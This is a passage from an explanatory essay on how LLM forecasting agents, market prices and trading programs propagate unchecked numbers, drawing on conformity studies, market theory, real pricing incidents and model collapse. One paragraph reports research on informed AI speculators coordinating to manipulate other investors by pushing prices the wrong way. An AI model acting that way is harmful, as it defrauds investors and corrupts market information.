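| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

One dissenter is often enough to stop a person from following a wrong majority. The large models also responded to a single dissenter, but one dissenter did not help the small and medium models, which mostly gave up the wrong answer as it lost its majority. The figures for small models come from only two models. If forecasting agents behave like the small and medium models, a single agent that reads the merger filing and answers 40% may not change the others' forecasts.

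Hashemi and colleagues review several related experiments. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) found that larger models were more independent. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models conformed more when they were uncertain and when their peers sounded confident. This supports the idea that weak private evidence encourages copying. A peer's confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy here, since the confidence may come from counting the same evidence twice.

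Following others can also correct mistakes, so the rate of conformity alone does not show whether conformity does harm. If an agent and the majority of its peers are equally accurate, there are as many questions that only the agent gets right as questions that only the majority gets right. Seeing the majority's answers then helps only if the agent corrects its wrong answers more often than it abandons right ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that wrong peers increased harmful changes more than correct peers increased useful ones. Under that pattern, an agent loses accuracy by looking at peers no more accurate than itself, but it may still gain if the majority is more accurate, which it often is.

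*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that LLM agents that change their answers to match a majority still represent their original premise. Anyone who counted only the final answers would miss this disagreement.

The way a prompt labels an answer's source can also affect how much influence the answer has. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compared friends, human experts and other LLMs as sources, and found that human experts had more influence than other LLMs. An AI's forecast could therefore gain influence in a forecasting pipeline if an analyst repeated it and the next system couldn't see that it came from an AI.

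Forecasters can exchange reasons as well as answers. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), each LLM read two other forecasters' probabilities and explanations before revising its own. Each was asked what evidence it had not considered and told not to feel obliged to change its forecast. Explanations give a model more to evaluate than a count of how many forecasters chose each answer, since it can check whether the arguments are good.

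A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. It also reports that giving agents separate evidence avoided herding and led to more substantive revisions than giving them all the same evidence. Different models may have helped because they made different errors, but the study of mixed groups did not measure this directly. An average improvement could also hide losses on questions where most of the group started out wrong. To find those losses, researchers would need to compare forecast scores before and after deliberation, separating questions where the initial majority was right from those where it was wrong.

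## How a market price loses information when traders rely on it

A trader who accepts a wrong price can lose money to someone who knows better, while an AI agent that copies a wrong answer from its peers usually loses nothing. This risk gives markets a protection that groups of agents often lack. But the protection depends on some traders gathering their own evidence, and the more they can learn from the price, the less reason they have to do so.

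### What a price contains

Someone who had read the merger filing correctly would sell the contract at 70 cents, and her sales would push the price towards 40. Informed trades like hers add evidence to the price, but other trades move it for reasons unrelated to the regulator. Some people bet for fun, and others sell because they need cash. An employee who expected to lose her job after the merger might put the chance of approval at 40% but still pay 45 cents as insurance, a risk premium of five cents.

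*What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices* (Bernanke, 2004) explains that the gap in yield between ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds combines a forecast of inflation with a premium for bearing inflation risk. Researchers had estimated this premium at 0.35 to 1 percentage point. The protected bonds were also harder to trade, which narrowed the gap. Both effects change over time, so a reader can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount.

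A price can also be out of date. If nobody has traded the merger contract since Monday, the latest price leaves out whatever people learned on Tuesday. Analysts often use the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell instead, but when those offers are 20 and 60 cents, the midpoint of 40 gives little information.

These problems are worse when few people trade. According to an analysis in Asterisk (2026), Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets averaged only $8,000 in trading. One of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week of December 2021, shortly before the Omicron variant arrived, and they did. A single miss proves little, but across thousands of markets, the analysis found that heavier trading went with better accuracy only in those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. For financial events, Baird-Remba (2026) reports in *Liquidity on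 Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* that patchy trading lets orders move prices unusually far.

Heavy trading brings a different risk because it gives people more to gain from cheating. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studied Polymarket contracts on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall over periods of five minutes to four hours. Signs of manipulation clustered in the bitcoin contracts, which had by far the most trading, at roughly $30 million a day. Settlement manipulation distorts the number that decides a contract, so even the recorded outcome can be misleading.

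### Why somebody has to be paid for research

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argue that a market price cannot keep revealing everything informed traders know. If it did, anyone could read the price for free and do as well as someone who had paid for research, so traders would stop paying for it. But if they all stopped, the price would reveal nothing and research would become profitable again, so neither situation can last.

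Their solution is a price that reveals only part of the evidence. In their model, an asset's return has one part that traders can learn by paying a cost *c* and another that nobody can learn in advance. Informed traders buy more after good news, which raises the price. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so other traders who see a high price can't tell whether it reflects good news or a shortage. Traders switch between doing research and relying on the price until the two are equally worthwhile. At that point,

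1 − *R*² = (*e*^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*.

Here *R*² is the squared correlation between the price and the learnable part of the return, so a value of 1 means the price reveals all of that part. Traders' risk aversion is *a*, and *n* is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the rest.

If the two parts vary equally (*n* = 1) and research costs enough to make *e*^(2*ac*) equal to 1.1, *R*² is 0.90. Doubling the cost lowers *R*² to 0.79, and halving the cost raises it to 0.95. If *e*^(2*ac*) reaches 2, nobody does research and the price carries no information.

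The formula has no term for the amount of random trading. More random trading hides informed traders' activity better, which raises their profits and attracts more researchers. In this model, the effects of the extra random trading and the extra research cancel exactly. With no random trading, the contradiction returns. Grossman and Stiglitz also found that trading disappears as random trading approaches zero, because nearly everyone comes to hold the same beliefs.

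Somebody therefore has to lose money to the people who do the research. CBS News cited an analysis in which more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the U.S. midterms (*Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*). That fits the theory, although it doesn't show that the winners had done any research.

If AI makes it cheaper to read filings, *c* falls and prices should become more informative. A program that reads only the price does not contribute to this improvement, because it does not lower the cost of finding anything out.

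### Better forecasts and less revealing prices

Better AI may also change what a price reveals even if investors all keep gathering evidence. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, models investors who all see the same public records and each have an imperfect private clue. Suppose one investor learns from a supplier that a company's orders are strong. If her AI has already inferred strong sales from published reports, the clue changes her forecast less, so she trades on it less and the price reveals less of it. But a better forecast also makes her more certain, which encourages larger trades. Shimao proves that, under certain conditions, the reduction in trading on private clues is the larger effect when the better AI first enters the market.

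In a numerical example, the precision with which prices revealed private news fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrived, then to 2.07 after investors retrained their models on the new prices, a total drop of about 16%. In one case, much of the additional loss came from investors who had not bought the better AI but had retrained on prices that other people's AI had changed.

The same prices became more useful to investors with weaker tools, because the advanced AI's trades reflected some of its analysis of public records. Shimao also ran markets in which neural networks learned to trade. As more investors adopted the stronger AI, the forecasting benefit of seeing the price rose by 12.4% for an observer with limited tools and fell by 6.8% for one with advanced tools. The benefit of upgrading to the stronger AI fell by 44%, because investors could get more of its analysis from the price.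 One would expect this from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument.

A system may also count a company's reports twice if it reads them and then treats the share price as separate evidence.

Evidence from outside the simulations is more limited. Across 58,807 quarterly results from US companies, adding current market information reduced a simple model's squared forecast error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. In a separate test with 50 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol responded about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 to a hypothetical private estimate of earnings when both models could see past market returns. These results fit the theory, but neither test measured whether AI trading had made real prices less informative.

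### How long a copied error lasts

A simple model shows how copying can keep a wrong price in place. Suppose traders who believe the last price have a share α of the money in the merger market. The rest belongs to traders who have read the filing and put the chance of approval at 40%. In the basic market that Wolfers and Zitzewitz described, the price is a wealth-weighted average of beliefs, so

new price = α × last price + (1 − α) × 40.

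Each round multiplies the error by α. After *t* rounds, α^*t* of the original error remains, and the error halves every ln(0.5)/ln(α) rounds. The table starts from the mistaken price of 70 cents.

| Share of money that repeats the last price (α) | Rounds for the error to halve | Price after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 40.0 cents |
| 0.9 | About 7 | 50.5 cents |
| 0.99 | About 69 | 67.1 cents |
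| 1 | Never | 70 cents |

When traders who rely on the market price go from holding 90% of the money to 99%, the share backing independent evidence falls from 10% to 1%, and an error in the price lasts about ten times as long.

New errors also build up. If random trades push the price up or down by about one cent each round, the typical error eventually reaches 2.3 cents at α = 0.9 and 7.1 cents at α = 0.99.

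This model illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate any real market. The values of α are invented, a round has no fixed length, and real traders would change their behaviour as they won or lost money.

The effect of copying also depends on which price the copiers accept. Traders who believe the *last* price will buy when the price drops below it, which slows the correction. Traders who accept whatever the *current* price is have no reason to buy or sell, so they don't directly distort the price. The people who read the filing set it, and it falls to 40 cents at once.

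### One bettor with a lot of money

No trader in that model permanently supported the mistaken price. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with a "whale", a rich bettor with a mistaken belief that never changes. If the whale has a share *k* of the money and overestimates the chance by *d*, the price settles *kd* too high. In the merger market, a whale with 30% of the money who believed the chance was 70% would hold the price at 49 cents instead of 40.

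Herding increases the error. Suppose the other bettors give weight *h* to the market price and 1 − *h* to accurate evidence. Under the same assumptions, the error becomes *kd*/(1 − (1 − *k*)*h*). With *h* = 0.5, the whale holds the price at about 54 cents. With *h* = 0.9, the price is about 64 cents. If everyone else only follows the market (*h* = 1), the price is 70 cents, and the whale sets it with less than a third of the money.

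In the simulations, a whale needed about 40% of the money to cause what the researchers considered a meaningful error. But that whale's estimate was only ten percentage points too high, and a whale with a larger error would need less money. The researchers also tested how quickly prices recovered from a whale with 30% of the money. Mild and moderate herding made little difference, while complete herding slowed the recovery and made the price swing.

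The simulated market may recover more easily than a real one because every bettor gets a free new signal of the truth at each step. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument is about markets where people have to pay for such signals.

Some older markets kept out very large traders by limiting positions. PredictIt, for example, capped them at $3,500 in 2025. Smart and colleagues contrast this with Kalshi, which allows multi-million-dollar positions in some markets, and Polymarket, which has no binding limit per trader. In 2024, a French bettor staked $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket and temporarily raised Trump's odds. Trump won, so a bet large enough to move the price is not necessarily mistaken.

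In a small market, a trader can move the price without being very rich. Asterisk put median trading volume in potentially useful markets at about $42,000, an amount that one person could match.

### How much trading is automated

The best available measurements show how few accounts do most of the trading, but not how many of those accounts are programs. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the largest 1% of Polymarket wallets accounted for 79.2% of the amount traded. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) separated traders who post offers from those who accept them. The top 1% had 84.1% of the volume in the first group and 69.7% in the second.

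Programs that trade all day could produce this pattern, but so could a few rich people. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several wallets and that several people may share one. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi's public trade data do not identify users at all, which makes them even less informative. None of these figures can supply a realistic value for α. Even a count of programs could not, because a program may read filings or merely follow the price.

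### Forecasts that guide the decisions they predict

So far, the regulator has ignored the market. Suppose instead that it approves the merger whenever the contract trades above 50 cents. If traders expect approval, they will bid the price up to nearly a dollar, and the regulator will approve. If they expect refusal, the price will fall to nearly zero, and the regulator will refuse. Either way, the forecast comes true and gets an almost perfect Brier score, but it contains no evidence about whether the merger is a good idea.

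A central bank would have a related problem if it followed private inflation forecasts too closely. Suppose it changed interest rates whenever the forecasts moved away from 2%. Forecasters who saw an oil shock coming would expect the bank to offset it, so they would keep predicting 2%. The bank, watching only the forecasts, would see no reason to act. Inflation would then miss 2%, and the forecasts would be wrong. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that strict targeting of private forecasts is typically inconsistent with an equilibrium in which forecasters understand the policy. More general rules based on forecasts can allow several self-consistent outcomes, as in the merger example. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may still be useful, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy.

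In his 2004 speech, Bernanke said that trying to meet the market's expectations of policy "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors". But he argued elsewhere that if a central bank explained its views clearly, market prices would become more efficient and market expectations would move closer to the bank's own.

Morris and Shin (2005), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, argued that steering the market's beliefs could prevent a central bank from learning from prices. The better the bank steers those beliefs, the more it sees "merely its own reflection" in prices. This would matter less if the bank knew far more than everyone else.

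Morris and Shin also describe what happened after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve began to emphasize growth in the money supply. It was already publishing weekly money figures, but the variance of the change in a short-term interest rate around each announcement became more than 30 times larger. Traders had good reason to react, since the figures had become a better guide to what the Federal Reserve would do. But a central bank that treated the reaction as independent news about the economy would have been partly observing its own influence.

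Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, distinguish two things people expect an efficient price to do, which are to predict an asset's value and to give decision-makers the information they need. A price can do the first without the second. Suppose a bank's shares are worth $80 if the bank is in fair condition and $50 if it is in trouble, but a government rescue would raise the $50 to $80. If traders expect a rescue whenever the bank needs one, the shares trade at $80 either way. The price predicts their value correctly, but the government can't use it to determine whether to act. Bond and colleagues cite research showing that a decision-maker in this position needs some independent information to reach the right result.

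Prices can also stop being useful because traders don't expect them to affect decisions. In one model, managers look at their company's share price to decide whether to invest in a project. If traders expect the managers to invest, they can profit from researching the project, and the price guides the decision well. If traders expect no investment, they don't do the research, so the price gives managers no reason to invest, and they don't. The price is accurate in both cases, but in the second the company may miss a good project.

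### When correcting a price pays

The main reply to these worries is that anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by trading against it, here called arbitrage. Smart and colleagues' simulations support this, since well-informed bettors made money from the whale's mistake. The reply holds when a trader has independent evidence and enough money to move the price, expects to earn more than the research and trading cost, and cannot lose that profit through other people's reactions to the trade.

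In the merger example, suppose a trader who has read the filing needs to sell 500 contracts to bring the price steadily down from 70 cents to 40. She receives an average of 55 cents per contract and expects to pay out an average of 40 cents, so her expected profit is $75. But there is a 40% chance that the regulator will approve the merger and she will lose $225. Her money is also tied up until the end of June. If finding and checking the filing takes a lawyer half a day, nobody will correct this price for the profit alone.

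AI may make even small pricing errors worth correcting. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. The founder whose AI had reportedly made $2 million on Kalshi told Alexander that it had already made the easy profits there, and that people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him. Arbitrage should work this way, but the profits that pay for research shrink as prices improve. The correction also depends on the AI reading the filing instead of starting from the price.

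When a price influences decisions, a trader who correctly spots a mistake may not profit from trading against it. Bond and colleagues describe a speculator who knows that a company's plan is bad. If she sells its shares, the manager may notice the fall and cancel the plan, which helps the company and reduces her profit, so she may decide not to sell. A speculator who knows nothing about the plan may have a reason to sell, because she can frighten the manager into cancelling a good plan and then profit from the damage.

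Informed traders can also profit by encouraging copiers instead of correcting them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. These speculators would know the price was wrong but could make money by pushing it further in the wrong direction before trading against it.

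## Trading and pricing incidents in which programs trusted a bad number

The merger market example is hypothetical, but real programs have acted on prices and headlines that nobody had checked. In the simplest known case, two Amazon booksellers' programs each used the other's price as a guide to what a book was worth.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

In spring 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Used copies started at $35.54, but the only two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

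Eisen watched the prices for some days and worked out the pricing rules, which Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* also describes. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, which then set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's.

Each rule makes sense by itself. Sellers often slightly undercut a rival to attract buyers, and *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a *Financial Times* report that they could buy software to do it. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and was relying on its good customer reviews. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would have to buy profnath's copy first, so it charged enough to cover that purchase and make a profit.

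Together, the rules made the price explode. In one full round, bordeebook's price changes by a factor of

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684,

so it rises by about 27% and doubles roughly every three rounds. After *t* rounds it is 1.2684^*t* times where it began. The highest price was $23,698,655.93, which is 10.78 times the $2,198,177.95 that Eisen's colleague first saw. The number of rounds between them is ln(10.78)/ln(1.2684), which comes to ten, or ten days at one round a day. If both programs had started near the $35.54 of the cheapest used copy, they would have needed about 56 rounds, or eight weeks, to reach the peak.

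Bordeebook's large markup only made the price rise faster. Any markup above 0.17% would have outweighed profnath's discount and raised the price without limit, while a smaller one would have sent it slowly towards zero. In the earlier model of a copied market price, the error faded because traders who had read the filing held some of the money. But each bookseller's rule used only the other's price, even though 15 used copies were for sale on the same page.

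The climb ended on 18 April, when profnath noticed it and cut the price, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011). Eisen saw profnath's copy fall to $106.23 and bordeebook's soon follow to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. The correction spread as easily as the error had, because bordeebook's program still based its price on profnath's current one. Unless one of the sellers also changed a ratio, the same climb would have begun again. Probably nobody lost money, since few people would pay $23 million for a book.

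### A false tweet about the White House

At about 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's account on Twitter (now X) posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell from 14,699 to 14,555, about 1%, International Business Times reported. Wang, Kisling and Lam (2013) reported in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* that the S&P 500, a broader index, lost $136 billion in value in about two minutes.

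Some trading firms run programs that scan the news for particular words and trade on them within a fraction of a second. The Portland Press Herald quotes Ron Brown, whose unit at Thomson Reuters sold news feeds for such programs. He said that "explosions" or "Obama" alone would not have triggered selling, but that even the slowest computer would have detected them in combination with "White House". His own service had already excluded Twitter because he thought it had too much noise and too little context.

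How much of the fall these programs caused is less certain. A blog post in Scientific American cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that algorithms accepted the message at face value, and Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* attributes most of the selling to computers. The speed of the fall supports this, but it doesn't show whether programs sold because they read the tweet or because the price was dropping. One of the experts Dawn quotes was also a well-known critic of computerized trading. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, asked two days later whether "high-frequency reading" had crashed the market.

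A program that read only prices would have detected a sudden fall and might have treated it as a sign that other traders knew something. Its own sales would then have made the fall look more serious to the next program, although the only evidence behind any of these sales was a 12-word message from a stolen account.

Within minutes, the Associated Press and the White House had denied the report and prices had recovered, according to KQED. The $136 billion fall in value was therefore brief, and most shareholders lost nothing, but those who sold near the bottom lost money. Someone who sold $100,000 of shares after a fall of 0.93% and bought them back at the old price would have lost about $930, and whoever took the other side of those trades would have gained it.

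### A tariff pause that nobody had announced

On 7 April 2025, share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 a.m., a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, about a 90-day pause in the tariffs. Hassett made no commitment on the president's behalf. Less than two hours later, people were repeating a headline that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China.

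The timeline below draws on PolitiFact, GBH (2025) and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

| Time in New York | What happened | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices began to climb | Unknown |
| 10:11 | The first known posts appeared on X | A distorted version of the interview |
| About 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with over 850,000 followers, posted the claim | A headline of unclear origin |
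| About 10:15 | A CNBC presenter read it out and said the channel would try to find its source | The claim circulating on X |
| By 10:18 | CNBC showed it in an on-screen banner | An employee's mistaken belief that it had been confirmed |
| 10:20 | Reuters published it | CNBC |

This incident closely resembles the invented merger pipeline, except that people did most of the copying. Each step made the claim look more reliable. The earliest post that Euronews (2025) found came from an account with 800 followers, and within ten minutes one of the world's main news agencies was publishing the same words. Walter Bloomberg has no connection with the Bloomberg news service, but The Journal notes that people had long considered it a reliable source of headlines. A good record of passing on other people's reports shows little about whether a particular report is true.

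Anyone who tried to trace the claim could have been led back to where they started. Reuters cited CNBC, whose presenter was echoing Walter Bloomberg's post, according to a *New York Times* account cited by The Journal. Euronews found a since-deleted Walter Bloomberg post that gave Reuters as its source.

The price itself also seems to have served as confirmation. CNBC said it showed the banner while "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time". Rising share prices made the rumour newsworthy, and the coverage then gave people a reason to buy. Shares climbed at 10:09, two minutes before the first known post, which suggests that some traders had seen the claim elsewhere. But prices were moving so much that morning that the lead could be chance.

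Fortune (2025) reported that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain when the White House called the report of a tariff pause "fake news". Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) described an 8% swing in about 30 minutes. At the peak, the rumour had added about $2.4 trillion to the value of US shares. As in 2013, the lasting losses fell on people who traded at the wrong moment, in this case by buying near the top. Programs surely did some of that buying, since they carry out much of the trading in US shares, but the public record mainly covers what journalists and X users did.

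Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, though not for China. A buyer who believed the false headline and held on would have made money, and someone who judged the headline only by the outcome might wrongly conclude that it was well founded.

### Collateral valued at an exchange's own prices

The most expensive of these errors came from crypto exchanges, where a price can directly trigger a sale. Customers can borrow against the tokens they hold. A program keeps revaluing this collateral, and if its value falls too low for the loan, the program sells it without asking the customer. This is called a liquidation. The program gets its prices from a price feed, or oracle. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) explains that lenders want these programs to act fast because the collateral may no longer cover the debt if a liquidation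 comes late. A program that waited to check every price would therefore also cause losses.

On 10 October 2025, crypto prices crashed and exchanges closed about $19 billion of customers' positions, the largest single-day liquidation in crypto history according to *Signals and Spoils* (2026). During the crash, three tokens became far cheaper on Binance, the largest exchange, than elsewhere. One was USDe, which its issuer, Ethena, designed to stay at $1. It fell to $0.65 on Binance but held its value on Curve, a market with much more USDe trading (Armani, 2025, *Dune Digest 032*). The other two, WBETH and BNSOL, represent ether and solana coins that their owners have locked up to earn rewards.

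Binance's program valued collateral in these tokens largely at the prices on Binance's own market. Suppose a customer held 100,000 USDe and owed $80,000. At $1 each, the tokens more than covered the loan. At 65 cents, the program would value them at $65,000 and liquidate the customer's position, even though, as Blockworks points out, Ethena was still paying $1 for each token that holders returned. If the exchange then sold the tokens on the same market, the price would fall again and the next customer's collateral would look too small. This is the same kind of loop as the booksellers', except that it lowers prices. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* blames this loop for turning a local shortage of buyers into a crisis for the whole exchange.

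Arbitrage did not prevent this because traders could not move money and tokens where they needed them. Anyone who could buy USDe at 65 cents and redeem it for $1 would have made 54% before costs. In The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly says Binance was so unstable that professional traders could not move their holdings. Binance later acknowledged that transfers between its customers' accounts had slowed from 21:18 to 21:51 UTC. Fees on the Ethereum network also jumped, and MEXC's *Binance Reveals Truth Behind October 10 Crypto Flash Crash* (2026) says this delayed trades that would have closed the price gaps between exchanges.

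The timing does not support some commentators' claim that this price feed caused the whole crash. In its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, Binance said that the wider market reached its low at 21:20–21:21 UTC and that the three tokens became badly mispriced only after 21:36. A news article that Cryptonewz (2026) reposted gives Binance's estimate that about 75% of the liquidations happened before then. Binance has an obvious interest in saying so, but trading records from a rival exchange, Hyperliquid, show the same early collapse. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) calculates from them that Hyperliquid forcibly closed about $2 billion of positions between 21:16 and 21:21, a quarter of an hour before Binance's feed went seriously wrong.

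If Binance's estimate is right, the bad valuations could have caused at most a quarter of the $19 billion, and probably much less, because many of the later liquidations would have happened anyway. According to CoinGecko, the head of the rival exchange OKX instead blamed a Binance promotion that paid 12% a year on USDe. Such an offer could have made the damage worse by encouraging people to hold more of the token and borrow against it, but it would not explain why prices elsewhere had already collapsed.

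Binance's compensation better indicates what the price feed cost. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports that Binance paid about $283 million to customers with the three tokens. Binance paid each liquidated customer the difference between the liquidation price and the market price at midnight UTC, according to CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena's USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash*. The $283 million is the company's own estimate and covers only a 40-minute window. Bloomberg Government's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) gives a later total of about $600 million, but that includes other offers to customers and businesses, so it is a poor measure of this one fault.

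Binance knew about the weakness. Blockworks reports that only days before the crash, Binance had announced plans to stop relying on its own market to value some of these tokens. After the crash, it added the tokens' redemption price to its calculation and set a minimum price for USDe.

*Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) argues that price feeds are most likely to go wrong when markets are in trouble, because large price swings make manipulation more rewarding and busy networks delay updates. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the events of October 2025, when some assets fell by more than 90% on some exchanges while staying fairly stable on others, according to CoinDesk Data's *How CCIX Performed During Crypto's Largest Liquidation Event* (2025). CoinDesk sells reference prices, so it benefits when people distrust those of a single exchange. A feed's average accuracy is therefore a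 poor guide to its safety, since an error can do more harm during a crash, when programs are already deciding whose collateral to sell.

### The Flash Crash, when buyers disappeared

Misplaced trust in prices explains much less of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, although programs also traded at absurd prices that day. In a joint report that September, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to a mutual fund company that began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

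The misleading number the program relied on was trading volume. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had begun passing the same contracts back and forth, and each trade added to the volume. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up owning only about 200 more than before. The fund's program treated the high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

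The regulators found that standing offers to buy these futures had meanwhile shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, and prices started to recover.

Individual shares then had their own crisis. Many firms had set their programs to pause after an unusually large price move. In deciding whether to restart them, the people in charge considered, among other things, whether the prices they saw were data errors. That was a sensible check, and it might have helped in the earlier cases, but when many firms stopped buying at once, the remaining orders had almost nobody to trade with. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their levels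 moments earlier.

In the regulators' account, prices fell mainly because buyers disappeared, though the regulators did not estimate how much of the fall this explained. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of detailed records from the futures market, is consistent with this. It found a large but brief imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers, and concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash, since they traded as they had on the previous three days.

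Trust in prices played a smaller part in the crash. The SEC (2010) told the US Senate two weeks later that the faulty prices had directly harmed investors who traded on them. For example, an investor with a standing instruction to sell a share if it fell below $30 could have sold it for far less, even though nothing about the company had changed. Those sales added to the fall, but only after an initial fall had triggered them.

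### Errors that nobody reports

These five events came to light because the numbers were absurd or because an authority quickly denied a false report. A $23 million book is obviously mispriced, and the White House could say within minutes whether it had been bombed. A merger contract priced at 70 cents instead of 40 would not look odd, and no one could confirm the error until June. Such errors are therefore probably smaller, more common and longer-lasting than the known cases suggest.

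The record also leaves out near misses. If a trading firm's program ignored the 2013 tweet because a second source had not confirmed it, the firm had no reason to tell anyone. Without a count of the bad numbers that programs rejected, we cannot tell how often they accept one or how much a particular check helps.

Only the Amazon case shows this fault without other causes mixed in. The 2013 incident began with a deliberate deception, and a person reading the same message from the same account might also have believed it. In October 2025, the bad price led to losses because customers had borrowed. Those who held USDe without borrowing against it still had their tokens when the price recovered, but those whose collateral Binance had sold did not.

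The programs in these cases also followed fairly simple rules, such as multiplying a rival's price, matching keywords or comparing collateral with a loan. All five events happened before 2026, and none is known to have depended on a decision by an LLM agent or on a prediction-market price. An LLM would probably flag a $23 million textbook, because its training data includes enough about books to show what they normally cost. A wrong but plausible probability would be much harder for it to detect. GPT-4.5 mostly copied the prices in its ForecastBench prompts, and a prompt of that kind would not have shown whether a price was based on a misread filing.

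## When forecasts become training data

An AI forecaster trained on a wrong price keeps the mistake after the price is corrected, while one that copied the price from its prompt can stop making the mistake right away. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and correcting the target later does not change them back. Suppose developers use the merger market's 70% as a training target in January. The model learns to associate filings like this one with a 70% chance of approval, and it may apply that association to other mergers long after this contract has fallen back to 40 cents.

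The mistake can also pass to later models if developers train them on earlier models' outputs. Most research on such synthetic data concerns text and images, but the basic problem appears even with a list of numbers.

### Refitting a normal distribution

In a simple simulation, a program draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution, the bell curve defined by its mean and standard deviation. It estimates both from the sample, draws 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, discards the old ones and repeats.

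If the current variance is σ² and the sample size is *n*, the next estimate of the variance is

σ² × χ² / (*n* − 1),

where χ² is a random number from the chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier averages exactly 1, so no single step is biased. But a fall of 20% followed by a rise of 20% leaves 96% of the original, and over many generations such losses add up. The multiplier's logarithm averages about −1/(*n* − 1). With *n* = 100, the typical variance therefore shrinks by about 1% a generation and the typical standard deviation by about 0.5%, although individual runs differ widely.

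| Sample size | Generations until the typical standard deviation halves |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12 |
| 100 | 137 |
| 1,000 | About 1,400 |

Rare events disappear first. Under the original curve, the chance of drawing a value at least three standard deviations from the mean is 1 in 370. After 21 generations with *n* = 100, the typical standard deviation is only 10% lower, but the chance of drawing a value that far from the mean is about 1 in 1,200, even if the mean has not moved. Once the standard deviation has halved, the chance is about 1 in 500 million.

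The mean usually moves, because each estimate is slightly off and later generations no longer have the original data to correct it. Its steps get smaller as the spread shrinks, and eventually it stops. Unless *n* is very small, about half of all runs end with almost no spread around a mean that is more than 0.8 of an original standard deviation from the true one.

Rare categories can also disappear from the training data. Suppose courts block one merger in 100, and a model generates 100 imaginary mergers at that rate to train its successor. The chance that none of them is blocked is 0.99^100, or 37%. If that happens and the successor learns only from those mergers, it will never generate a blocked merger, and neither will any later model trained only on its predecessor's output.

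Larger samples slow the loss, and fast enough growth can stop it. If each generation draws twice as many numbers as the last, starting from 100, the typical standard deviation ends up only about 1% too low. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that samples must grow even faster when the estimates are biased. For example, dividing by *n* instead of *n* − 1 in the variance formula, a common shortcut, makes the estimate slightly too small. With *n* fixed at 100, the standard deviation then halves in 69 generations instead of 137.

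### The first demonstration in language models

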